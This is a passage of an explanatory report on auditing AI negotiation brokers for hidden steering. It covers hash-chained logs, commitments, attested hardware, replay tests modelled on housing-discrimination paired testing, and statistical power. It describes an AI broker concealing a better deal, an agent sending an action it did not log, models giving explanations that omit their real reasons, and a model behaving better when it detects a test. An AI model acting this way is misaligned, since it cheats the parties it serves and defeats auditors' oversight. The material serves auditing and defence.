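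Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Adding a joint fingerprint for each batch of 100 entries caught those changes too. Neither method detected a second, internally consistent version of the log, but comparing that version with fingerprints stored on a blockchain exposed it every time. The researchers estimated that storing these fingerprints would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

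Until a fingerprint leaves the operator's computers, the operator can rewrite everything logged since the last one. An operator that sends one fingerprint a day could wait for a one-hour negotiation to end, see how it turned out and then write the log. It could also delay a fingerprint and blame a technical fault, so somebody has to check that fingerprints arrive on time.

### Entries that are false or missing from the start

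A dated fingerprint is evidence that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that the fingerprint doesn't show that the record is true. If the broker's software falsely records that it considered only D2, D4 and D5, the hash chain will preserve that false statement.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the problem of missing entries with an invented company whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, a separate system that all outgoing email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. Nobody can tell from the log whether the agent sent the fourth outside its logged path, the entry went missing, or a person used the same account.

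Zhao also proves that better cryptography can't solve this. An agent that does something forbidden and leaves it out of the log can produce the same log as an agent that did only what the log lists. An auditor who reads only the operator's own log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so can never safely confirm that the agent kept to the rules. However, a single violation in the log can be enough to prove that it did not.

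Zhao reports an experiment from a 2026 preprint, *Hearsay*, that found the same weakness in practice. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an AI agent's records. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Zhao advises naming a second writer, someone outside the audited party's control who keeps a separate record, for every kind of action that matters. This would be easy for much of a broker's work, since A and B have copies of every message they received and the provider of an outside database knows what the broker looked up. But only the broker sees which deals it considered, and the record of those deals is the one that would expose the missing D1.

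An operator could partly fix this by having another organisation run the search program and record every deal it finds. The model that picks the menu would then choose from a list the operator didn't write. But the model could still generate a deal itself and not disclose it, or word its queries to steer the search program's results.

Even good records are of little use if the operator's claim is vague. Zhao proposes that a claim about an AI agent should specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. "Our broker treats both sides fairly" doesn't meet this standard, but an auditor could test the claim that every menu in March included all the deals in the search log that gave both parties at least 5. The broker in the example would fail this test because D1 and D4 both qualify and neither was on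 the menu.

### Sealed envelopes

A hash chain fixes the order and content of a record after the broker has seen everything. When the parties need to fix a statement before anyone else can react to it, they can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope.

Suppose B wants to fix a bid of 60 without showing it yet. B picks a long random number r, calculates c = Commit(60, r) and sends only c. Later, B reveals 60 and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives c. The scheme has to be hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about the bid from c, and binding, so that B can't find a different bid and a random number that give the same c. If the calculation didn't include r, anyone could find the bid by trying every plausible amount until one gave c.

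One well-known method, the Pedersen scheme, uses

Commit(m, r) = gᵐ · hʳ,

where g and h are elements of a suitable mathematical group. For any given c, each possible message m has some r that fits, so c alone gives nothing away. To open the same c in two different ways, B would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible in such groups (finding the power of g that equals h). On its own, the scheme leaves one opening for a dishonest go-between. It could multiply B's commitment by g² and pass on a valid commitment to 62 without ever learning that B had bid 60. Digital signatures can prevent this.

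*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) applies the idea to the second-price auctioneer in Akbarpour and Li's work, who can invent a rival bid to raise the price. Every bidder sends the auctioneer a sealed bid, and she forwards all the sealed bids to all the bidders. The bidders open their bids only after that, and she forwards the opened bids too. She can no longer invent a bid of 99 after seeing a bid of 100, because every bid must be sealed and forwarded before any is opened.

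The auctioneer can still invent bidders and seal bids for them in advance. If she had to open every envelope, this wouldn't help her, because an invented bid would only act as a minimum price that she set without knowing the real bids. But the auction can't require every envelope to be opened, since a real bidder might lose his connection and stall the sale. The natural solution is to count an unopened bid as zero. This gives the auctioneer a new safe deviation, in which she seals several false bids and opens only the useful ones.

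Ferreira and Weinberg give an example with one real buyer, who is equally likely to value the item at 1 or 2, and a minimum price of 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1, but a dishonest one can seal a false bid of 2 and wait for the buyer to open his. If he bid 2, she opens the false bid, and he wins the tie but pays 2. If he bid 1, she leaves the false bid sealed, and he pays 1. This raises her average income to 1.5.

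The remedy is to fine anyone who leaves a bid sealed and give the money to the winner. With a fine of 1, the auctioneer gains nothing from a false bid. She still earns 2 when the buyer bids 2. But when he bids 1, she earns nothing, because she either opens her false bid and loses the sale, or leaves it sealed and pays the 1 she collects back to him as the fine. Her average income is 1, the same as if she had been honest.

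The size of the fine depends on how common very high valuations are. If they become rare quickly enough (technically, if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate), a fine equal to the best minimum price is enough, however many bidders there are. The auction then has all the properties that Akbarpour and Li proved incompatible without cryptography, except that it needs two rounds instead of one. If very high valuations are somewhat more common, the fine may have to grow with the number of bidders, and a small gain from cheating can remain.

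For some distributions of buyers' values, no fine is large enough to deter false bids. Suppose the chance that a buyer values the item at more than x is 1/x, for every x above 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1 on average. A dishonest one can seal n false bids, the lowest at n² times the fine and each of the others at n² times the one before. She then opens only those the buyer can beat. She rarely pays fines, so they cost her at most 1/n on average, while the buyer's payments average at least n − 1/n, so her earnings grow without limit as she adds false bids.

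An operator could use commitments to seal its list of fees before a negotiation and open it afterwards, so that it couldn't adjust the list to fit the result. As in Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, it could cheat by sealing several different lists and opening the most convenient one, so the rules should allow one sealed list per negotiation and penalise an operator that fails to open it. The penalty would have to be larger than in the auction, because the auctioneer there wants only the proceeds of the sale, while a broker's operator may earn a fee elsewhere that is worth more to it than the fine.

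### Running the broker in attested hardware

Forethought suggests securing a broker with cryptography and published code. An operator could do this by running the broker inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens there.

Before sending anything, A and B would ask the hardware for an attestation, a signed statement that includes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. If this fingerprint matched that of the published code, they would encrypt their wishes so that only that program could read them.

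Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest the same approach, attestation, for the software that records an agent's actions, though they haven't built it. At present, an auditor has to trust that the operator sent every action through the recorder. With attestation, the auditor could check that an unmodified program controlled both the actions and the recording. A stolen signing key or a leak outside the protected area could still defeat the system.

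An attestation shows which code ran, but not whether that code was neutral. A program containing the instruction "prefer deals that use our delivery firm" would still receive a valid attestation. A and B could find that line by reading the published code, but they would have little chance of finding a preference that came from training, because it would be spread across the model's billions of numbers. The operator still controls what goes into the protected area, so it could supply a list of delivery firms that omits the cheapest rivals. Attestation is most useful when an auditor has already tested a copy of the broker, because the parties can then check that they are using the version that was tested.

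### Who may read the log

A log detailed enough for an audit includes the least that each party would accept, so a thief, or a court order obtained by one side, could expose both parties' limits.

The most protective solution is to encrypt the log and open it only in a dispute, while an outsider holds fingerprints that reveal nothing useful. But B had no reason to complain about D2, so nobody would ever open the log that showed D1. Sealed logs also depend on the operator storing them carefully. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if the encrypted entries are lost and there is no other copy, the outside fingerprint proves only that a log once existed. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a failure in its own right, separate from whether the agent broke the rules. Otherwise, an operator might benefit from losing a log that shows wrongdoing.

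Alternatively, an independent auditor could read complete logs that the parties can't see. The auditor could start without a complaint and compare every deal the broker considered with the menu it showed. But one more organisation would then know both sides' limits. According to VDE, the draft ISO/IEC standard allows outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and deletion when they no longer need the data.

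Selective opening is a compromise between these two. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, a master secret generates a key for each batch of entries, and the batch key generates a separate key for each entry:

entry key = KDF(batch key, entry number),

where KDF is a function that derives new keys from old ones and can't feasibly be run backwards. The operator can hand over the keys to three entries out of a thousand. The auditor decrypts them, checks them against the outside fingerprint and learns nothing about the other 997. This works only while the operator cooperates and nobody demands more. Anyone who obtains the batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read the whole batch.

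Selective opening suits disputes about a particular message. If A suspects that the broker falsely told it that B insisted on D2, a few entries could settle the matter. Selective opening is much less suited to finding a missing deal, because the auditor would need the full list of deals considered and both parties' gains from each. If the operator picks the entries, it can open only the flattering ones, much as Ferreira and Weinberg's auctioneer opens only the bids that are useful to her.

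The most workable way to audit for steering may be to keep a sealed log and have an auditor pick a random sample of negotiations to read in full. Operators might eventually be able to prove that a log satisfies a rule without opening it, using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that Bindschaedler and colleagues mention as a direction for later work. Such a proof would cover only the entries in the log, so it would not reveal a deal that the broker had left out.

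### What never reaches the log

Even an accurate log has no entry for a deal the broker never looked for. An auditor can sometimes see that the search was lopsided, for example if the broker made 200 database queries about the operator's delivery firm and five about its rivals. But the auditor can't tell from the log what a fairer search would have found.

Someone also has to decide in advance what the software will record. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery, a publication about legal evidence, argues that such decisions determine which questions people can later use the log to answer. If the software records one request in a hundred to save money, it will probably miss the negotiation that someone later disputes. If the log has no field for uncertainty, a reader may conclude that the system was never uncertain. The essay also calls the log a first draft of the operator's defence, but most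 of that argument fails under questioning, because ordinary engineering reasons can explain the same choices.

The broker's reasons are harder still to record. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. They say that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that some model providers may forbid customers to store it. A broker's log could include this reasoning where the provider allows it, and an auditor should not ignore a line such as "D1 pays us nothing". But the absence of such a line proves little. Li (2026) notes in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023), that a model can give a fluent explanation that leaves out something that influenced its answer. A broker could write that it dropped D1 because the delivery dates were risky, and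 the log would record that explanation whether or not it was the real cause.

Many AI products pass a request through several models, only one of which responds to the user. Li found that inspecting only the user-facing model can miss the source of a preference, so a broker's log has to cover every model and the messages between them.

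## Rerunning the broker with changed information

Even a complete log records only what the broker did while its operator stood to earn a fee. To find out what the broker would have done without the fee, the auditor has to run it again. In a replay test, the auditor takes a recorded or invented case, changes one piece of information and checks whether the broker's proposal changes too. Fair housing groups in the United States have used a similar method on human estate agents since the 1960s.

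### The procedure

Because a language model's answers vary, the auditor first needs to know how much they differ when nothing changes.

1. Choose a case and freeze everything the broker received, including both parties' answers, its instructions, the model version and the results of any database searches.
2. Run the broker on the unchanged case many times, say 50, and count how often each deal appears on the menu.
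3. Change one input and nothing else.
4. Run the changed case the same number of times, and pair each run with an unchanged one. If the software allows it, give both runs in a pair the same random seed.
5. For each pair, note whether the change moved the result toward the deal that the operator favours, away from it, or neither.
6. Compare the two counts, then repeat the procedure with other cases.

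Two menus can have some items in common, so step 2 needs a measure of overlap. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, divide the number of items two runs have in common by the number that appear in either, and average this over all pairs of runs. If one run shows D2 and D5 and another shows D2 and D3, the overlap is 1/3. They also compare the amounts allocated to each item, because one of their simulated advisers chose the same shares every time but divided the money differently. A broker could also show the same deals at different prices.

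High stability alone isn't a good sign. The same adviser always split a small order into pieces, which cost the customer an extra fee. A broker that hides D1 in every run would also look perfectly stable.

The auditor's own software can also distort the results. Barbieri and colleagues initially set a length limit that cut off one model's answer midway, which made it look as if the model had decided to recommend nothing.

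Replaying a whole negotiation is harder than replaying one answer, because the recorded replies stop making sense once the broker shows a different menu. If D1 takes the place of D5, the log doesn't show what A would have said about it. The simplest solution is to stop each run at the first menu. Alternatively, the auditor can have AI models play A and B, using the wishes in the log, and see which deal they reach. However, the simulated parties add variation of their own and may not bargain as the real ones would.

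### Four changes and what should happen

The table applies four changes to the five-deal example, in which the broker shows only D2 (worth 8 to A and 4 to B) and D5 (worth 9 and 2). The table is for a broker that steers toward whichever deal pays its operator and is otherwise neutral.

| Change | A neutral broker | The broker in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the parties' names but not their wishes | Proposes the same deal | Still steers toward D2 |
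| Change an irrelevant detail, such as a reference number | Proposes the same deal | Still steers toward D2 |
| Improve B's no-deal outcome by 3 | Gives B at least as much as before | Still steers toward D2, so B still gets 4 |
| Move the operator's profit from D2 to D1 | Proposes the same deal | Steers toward D1 |

The broker passes the first three checks and fails only the last. The others are still useful because they can expose different faults.

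Swapping the names would catch a broker that favours A because A is a regular customer. After the swap, the company called A has B's wishes, so this broker would switch from D2 to D3, which is worth 8 to the company with those wishes. A name can also be linked to relevant information, such as a record of paying on time. The auditor should therefore swap only the names and keep each record with its original wishes.

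Changing an irrelevant detail is mainly a control. If a new reference number alters the menu as often as a change in the operator's profit does, the auditor has found no evidence of steering. The detail has to be irrelevant to the choice of options, which a new office address might not be, since it might affect delivery costs.

For the check on the no-deal outcome, suppose B receives an outside offer worth 3 more than its previous alternative. B's gains are now 3 from D1, 1 from D2, 5 from D3, 2 from D4 and −1 from D5, while A's gains stay the same. A broker that promised to maximise the smaller of the two gains would have proposed D1 before and would now propose D3, so B's stronger position gets it a better deal. Under most bargaining rules, B's share would rise or stay the same, although a rule meant to help the needier party could reduce it. The auditor should look at what B receives rather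 than its gain over the no-deal outcome, because that gain falls from 6 to 5 even though B prefers D3 to D1.

The broker in the example keeps steering toward D2. B gets no less than before, so the broker passes. Its failure to respond to B's better alternative is suspicious, but the auditor can't call it a breach without a declared rule that specifies how much more B should get.

For the last check, the auditor can edit the broker's instructions if they list the operator's partner firms. A preference that came from training could survive this edit, so the auditor should also swap the delivery firms. The operator's firm then delivers under D1 and D1's original firm delivers under D2, at the same price and speed.

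Even this could miss a preference that doesn't depend on the firm's name. If training taught the model to favour overnight delivery, which in practice only the operator's firm offers, the broker would still favour it after the swap because D2 would still include it. Removing overnight delivery from D2 would change what the deal is worth to A and B, so even a neutral broker might have good reason to change its proposal.

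### Paired tests of estate agents

"Steering" has a narrower meaning in American housing law than it does for AI brokers. Newsday's *They call it steering* explains that the law bars estate agents from directing white buyers to one community and equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian buyers to another. The motive differs from an operator's fee, but the agent influences customers in the same way as an AI broker, by choosing what each one sees. Buyers can rarely detect steering because each sees only one list of homes.

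Paired testing compares the lists. *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross, 2002) describes how two testers, one white and one from a minority group, make the same inquiry with similar incomes and family circumstances. Each reports separately on what happened, and a third person compares the reports.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has paid for a national study of this kind about once a decade since 1977. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on the fourth, which covered 28 metropolitan areas. It consisted of 8,047 paired tests, 4,838 for rentals and 3,209 for sales, according to HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). For each test, the researchers picked a recent advertisement at random and sent two testers of the same gender and similar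 age, both clearly able to afford the home. Each tester recorded every home the agent recommended or showed.

Agents seldom turned minority testers away, but they mentioned 17.0% fewer homes to Black testers, and 15.5% fewer to Asian testers, than to white testers. The difference for Hispanic testers was not statistically significant.

Results from individual pairs are much noisier. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) reports that in sales tests with one Black and one white tester, agents told the white tester about more homes in 46.1% of pairs and the Black tester about more in 32.6%. The first figure, called the gross measure, would greatly overstate discrimination on its own, because an agent may be busier on one day than another, or a home may sell between the two visits. Turner and colleagues therefore emphasise the net measure, which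 is the first figure minus the second, here 13.5 percentage points.

The net figures for steering were smaller, at 5.0 points for Black buyers and 5.9 for Asian buyers. When agents showed white testers whiter neighbourhoods than they showed the testers' minority partners, the white share of residents differed by about 17 points on average. But agents also showed some minority testers whiter neighbourhoods than they showed the testers' white partners, by 14 to 15 points. Across all the tests, the neighbourhoods agents recommended to white testers were less than 2 points whiter.

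The subtraction assumes that agents only ever favour the minority tester by chance. Ross points out that an agent might avoid showing a white tester a home in a minority neighbourhood because of the tester's race, which would make the net measure too low. His remedy is the "sandwich test", with two white testers and one minority tester. Race can't explain differences in how an agent treats the two white testers, so those differences show how much chance contributes. Pitingolo and Ross report that a small trial of three-person tests in 2002 found no sign that the net measure was too low. The second white tester serves the same purpose as the unchanged reruns in step 2 of the replay test. Reruns are more exact, because an auditor can give a broker an identical case 50 times, while no two people conduct a visit in quite the same way.

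In 2019, the New York newspaper Newsday published a smaller investigation, *Long Island Divided*, in which 25 trained testers with hidden cameras carried out 86 paired tests. The 93 agents they met suggested 5,763 listings. Two fair housing experts separately reviewed the suspicious cases, and the newspaper counted a case only if both saw evidence of a violation. By that standard, agents treated Black testers worse than their white partners in 49% of tests, Hispanic testers in 39% and Asian testers in 19%. The evidence suggested steering in 21 of the 86 tests.

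These percentages aren't comparable with HUD's net figures. Newsday had no pairs of same-race testers, so it couldn't measure how often agents treat similar customers differently by chance. The experts' review probably removed some chance differences, but nobody knows how many.

One pair shows why changing only one thing matters. Both testers wanted a $500,000 home near Bethpage, a mostly white community. The white tester told the agent that her mother lived there, and the Black tester said that her husband worked there. The white tester received 18 listings in mostly white Levittown, and the Black tester received three. Only the Black tester received listings in two communities that were more diverse. One of the experts wrote that even a wish to keep the white tester near her mother wouldn't explain why the Black tester received so few listings in Levittown. A lawyer for the agent later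 said the agent had thought the Black tester could be more flexible about location, an explanation that would not have arisen if both testers had told the same story.

A single pair is also weak evidence against an individual. Newsday later reported that New York State had penalised 15 of the 36 agents named in the investigation. The state had dropped or declined to prosecute 12 cases, judges had dismissed charges in four, and five were pending. In one dismissed case, an agent gave a Hispanic tester more than 60 listings in Huntington and a white tester none. The judge found too little proof of the testers' race, or that the agent knew one was Hispanic. An auditor of an AI broker should similarly confirm that the model received the changed information.

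The economist John Yinger found that steering became more common in HUD's studies from 1989 to 2012, while other forms of discrimination declined, according to the Maxwell School's *Yinger cited in Newsday article on real estate steering* (2019). Overt refusals have become rare, and Turner and colleagues recommend regular testing because victims can't easily detect the discrimination that remains.

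Testers also have to behave like real customers. Ross notes that many independent mortgage brokers get most of their clients through referrals and would notice a sudden increase in direct enquiries. An AI model may likewise detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

### A five-document test for AI agents

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, by Usman (2026), applies a paired design to AI agents that make decisions based on documents someone else has selected. The agents advised a company on six decisions about remote work, such as where to hire and whether to expand its offices. Each decision had three options, scored 0 for office-centred, 1 for hybrid and 2 for remote-centred.

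In the short test, an agent read five posts in favour of office work in one run and five in favour of remote work in another. The two sets matched in how strongly they took a side and how heated they were. Usman then calculated

Δ = average of (score after office posts − score after remote posts).

A Δ of 0 means the choice of posts made no difference on average. A Δ of −1 means it moved the decision one full step in the direction of the posts.

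Usman repeated the comparison with 45 different posts to see whether the short test could predict the result of the long one. The main trial used three families of openly available models that had not been used to design the test. Each family faced six decisions, giving 18 combinations of model and decision, with 20 pairs of runs per combination. The rankings from the short and long tests agreed closely (a correlation of 0.855, where 1 is perfect agreement). The short test's predictions of Δ were off by 0.167 on average, compared with 0.436 for a forecast that the posts would never matter.

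In 13 of the 18 combinations, the 45 posts changed the score by at least 0.20. The short test predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, but at the same threshold it flagged only nine and missed four. On how to organise teams, for example, the model Apertus barely reacted to five posts (−0.05) but shifted by −0.35 after 45. In one of the nine flagged combinations, the test predicted the wrong direction, because the model moved against the five posts but with the 45. The test raised no false alarms, so a flag is a good reason to investigate, but a model that passes could still be easy to steer.

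Usman's controls resemble the check with an irrelevant detail. One small model, Llama 3.2-3B, changed 34 of its 50 decisions when it read mostly office posts instead of mostly remote ones, but reordering the same posts had no clear effect. Order did affect *CAVEAT*'s shopping agents. Another model, Gemma 4, chose the hybrid option in all 300 trials, but it may still have been steered, because a test with only three possible answers can't detect changes too small to switch its answer.

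The results for stronger systems were less clear. Usman tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, and the short test again ranked the combinations well. But none of the effects of 45 posts was statistically significant after correcting for the 18 combinations tested. The largest was −0.40, which would be substantial if real. With only 20 pairs per combination, the study can't rule out effects of that size.

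The short test also didn't reliably predict what happened when models received all 45 posts at once, as a broker might receive a case file (p = 0.071), so an auditor should present documents the way the broker normally receives them. The posts were all AI-generated and about one topic, so the results might not carry over to contracts.

Usman measured how easily whoever selects a model's documents can influence it, but did not test whether anyone was trying to do so. Warning the models that an untrusted system had chosen the documents made little difference on average. An operator that controls an AI broker's search tool could influence the broker this way, and the broker could influence a party's own AI delegate through the menu it selects for the delegate.

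### Distinguishing steering from chance

An auditor has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. It compares the null hypothesis, the test's starting assumption, to a legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. In a replay test, the presumption could be that the broker is neutral. The auditor also limits the risk of a false accusation, usually to 5%, which means wrongly accusing at most about one in 20 neutral brokers.

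McNemar's exact test suits this kind of paired data. Suppose an auditor takes 200 recorded negotiations and runs the broker twice on each, once with the operator's delivery firm in one of the deals and once with an equally good rival in its place. In 176 pairs, the firm makes no difference to whether the broker recommends that deal. In 18, the broker recommends it only when the operator's firm is involved, and in six, only when the rival is. The shift toward the operator's firm is

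(18 − 6) / 200 = 6 percentage points.

This is the same calculation as the net measure in housing studies. The National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* sorts pairs of testers into a two-by-two table and subtracts one of the two groups of pairs treated unequally from the other.

McNemar's test ignores the 176 pairs that came out the same. If the broker is neutral, each of the other 24 is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

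p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023,

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 24. The 2 at the front is there because an equally uneven split in the other direction would also count as evidence against neutrality. Since 0.023 is below 0.05, the auditor rejects the presumption that the broker is neutral. This doesn't mean there is only a 2.3% chance that it is neutral. It means that a neutral broker with 24 unequal pairs would produce a split this uneven about 2.3% of the time.

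The result would be less convincing if the auditor had tried several changes and reported only the most striking one. Usman used the Holm correction to guard against this. With three tests, the lowest p-value must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so a p-value of 0.023 would no longer be significant.

If all 200 pairs came from a single negotiation, the auditor would learn a lot about that negotiation but little about how the broker usually behaves.

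Small shifts require far more pairs. With 100 pairs and a split of 9 to 3, the shift would still be 6 points, but p would be 0.146. A standard approximation for the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the 5% threshold is

n ≈ (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − s²))² / s²,

where s is the true shift and d is the share of pairs in which the two runs differ.

| True shift | Pairs needed if 12% differ | Pairs needed if 30% differ |
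|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 230 |
| 6 points | 260 | 650 |
| 3 points | 1,040 | 2,600 |
| 1 point | 9,400 | 23,500 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. Even an audit with 200 pairs would miss a true 6-point shift about one time in three, so the auditor who used that many was a little lucky. An operator could exploit this by paying for a small audit and presenting the lack of a significant result as proof of neutrality. To prevent that, the auditor should report the smallest shift that the audit had a good chance of detecting.

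For a broker that handles 100,000 negotiations a year, a 1-point shift would mean about 1,000 extra deals for the operator's firm. Finding it with human testers would take more visits than HUD's whole national study used. Testing software mostly takes computing time. The auditor can also run each case several times and compare how often the broker recommends the deal in each version, which averages out some of the random variation and reduces the number of cases needed.

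### Getting the same answer twice

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word) and usually picking one at random. The random seed fixes the picks. The same model with the same input and seed should always give the same answer, but it often doesn't, because the probabilities can change slightly from run to run.

The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds down after each step. But it would calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. A server that runs a language model handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The broker's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Usually the difference is too small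 to matter. But if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They set a model to always pick the most likely word, gave it the same prompt 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since added similar options.

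An operator that runs its own model could use these options, although an exact repeat may still require the same hardware and software. An operator that rents a model from another company may not have them. Usman notes, for example, that Codex doesn't let users set a seed. Without them, the auditor has to rely on repeated runs and statistics.

Exact repetition is most useful for checking the log. If the recorded inputs, model version and seed don't reproduce the recorded menu, something in the log is wrong or missing. Exact repetition is less useful for detecting steering because, even with a fixed seed, a new reference number could change which of two almost equally likely words the model produces, and lead to a different menu. The auditor still needs many cases or many seeds to tell whether changes in the menu favour the operator.

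Another option is to leave less to the language model. In Barbieri and colleagues' reference system, ordinary software turns a customer's holdings, company data and available cash into a recommendation, and an automatic test confirms that the same inputs always produce the same output. A broker could search for deals in a similar way, so that only its conversation with the parties would vary between runs.

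Rerunning the broker gives only weak evidence about a past negotiation if the broker has changed since. By the time B complains, the operator may have updated the model, the instructions or the search tool. Usman recommends repeating an audit after any change to the model, its prompt or the software around it. Investigating an old case also requires keeping the old version, which may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

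Outside data causes a similar problem. The auditor can feed the broker the search results from the log, but a change in the case may lead the broker to run a search that isn't in the log, and a live database may contain different prices by then. A saved copy of the database would solve this, as long as both runs in each pair use the same copy.

An operator could also delete a slanted instruction shortly before an audit. The auditor should therefore replay the broker version logged as in use during the original interaction, and check it against a fingerprint that someone outside the operator's control already holds.

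## Testing which deals were left out

A replay test changes what the broker is given and checks whether its menu changes. An auditor can also have someone else search for deals using the same information the broker had. If that search finds D1, the deal the broker kept off the menu in the five-deal example, the auditor can calculate how much each party lost because it was left out.

### Why a menu is powerful even when anyone can refuse

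The classic analysis of this power, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), is about referendums. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can approve it or fall back on a status quo set by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass, and nobody else can propose an alternative.

Take a single voter whose ideal budget is v, and a status quo q that is below v. Assume that she judges a budget only by its distance from v, and minds too much exactly as much as too little. She will then accept a proposal p above v as long as it is no further from v than q is:

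p − v ≤ v − q, which means p ≤ 2v − q.

If v = 4 and q = 0, the voter accepts anything up to 8. (At exactly 8 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal count that as a yes.) An official who wants 10 therefore proposes 8 and wins, even though the voter wants 4, understands the proposal, knows her own preferences and is free to refuse.

The formula assumes symmetry, but Romer and Rosenthal prove without that assumption that a worse status quo gives the proposer more power. If q were 2 instead of 0, the official could get only 6. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is worse.

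The two numbers in the formula are close to what a broker asks each party at the start: what it wants and what it will get without a deal. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, show how much that knowledge can matter. In their model, the proposer offers a menu without knowing v. If low values of v are more common than high ones, the proposer does best to offer everything between the status quo and its own favourite, because a narrower menu would be refused too often. The voter with v = 4 then picks 4. Under other conditions, the proposer does best to offer only its favourite, 10. She refuses that and gets 0, which is no worse for her than 8. A proposer that knows v can always offer her a deal she barely prefers to no deal.

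The same acceptance rule already appears in designs for AI mediators. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a mediator that suggests compromise texts to groups. In the simplest version, a member approves any text that is closer to his ideal than the status quo is. This mediator aims for a point between the groups' positions, but a mediator with a different aim could exploit the same rule.

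### Counter-offers, extra options and minimum demands

Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The result changes a good deal if the voter can do more than say yes or no. If she can make the final offer, she proposes 4, and the official accepts because 4 is better than 0. If she can add an option to the menu, she adds 4 and chooses it. A rival official who wants low spending might add 2, which the voter prefers to 8, and the first official would then have to propose less than 6 to win. This competition pushes proposals toward 4, although Romer and Rosenthal left open whether it would remove all of the proposer's power.

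A right to make counter-offers helps a party only if it can name a better deal. Any voter can name the number 4, but to name D1, B would need to know which combinations of terms A would accept, and only the broker knows that.

One-sided evidence suggests that asking to see the alternatives helps when the AI already has them. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI travel assistants whose instructions mentioned sponsorship by certain airlines. Each assistant had two flights to choose from, one sponsored and about twice as expensive. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, this fell to 1.0%. B could ask a broker for a similar table, but the broker would still decide which deals went into it.

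A party that can't name a deal that was left out can still set a minimum value for the deals it will accept. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies a client whose agent examines n options and shows only one. The client announces in advance that it will refuse anything worth less than a certain amount. With a well-chosen minimum, the client gets on average at least half of what it would have got by searching through n options itself, however much the agent's interests differ from its own.

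Suppose each option is worth between 0 and 10 to the client, with every value equally likely, and the agent examines 20. The best of the 20 is worth 9.5 on average. If the client insists on at least 8, some option qualifies 98.8% of the time, so the client gets at least 7.9 on average. But if the agent examines only five options, nothing qualifies about a third of the time. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing what the agent earns.

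That conclusion may not hold when offers expire quickly. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) finds that in a related model, where options arrive one at a time, the client's guarantee gets much worse if the agent's own payoffs are hidden. This is another reason to log the operator's income from each deal.

Minimums are also harder to use with two clients. In the five-deal example, a minimum of 5 for B would rule out D2 and D5 and force the broker to show a deal that is better for B. But if A set a minimum of 7 for the same reason, no deal would satisfy both clients, and each would get nothing.

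More rounds of proposals don't always help either, at least in groups that decide by majority. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four policies. Here, the voters could be homeowners choosing a building plan.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | w | x | y | z |
| Owner 1 | z | w | x | y |
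| Owner 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Owner 3 | y | z | w | x |

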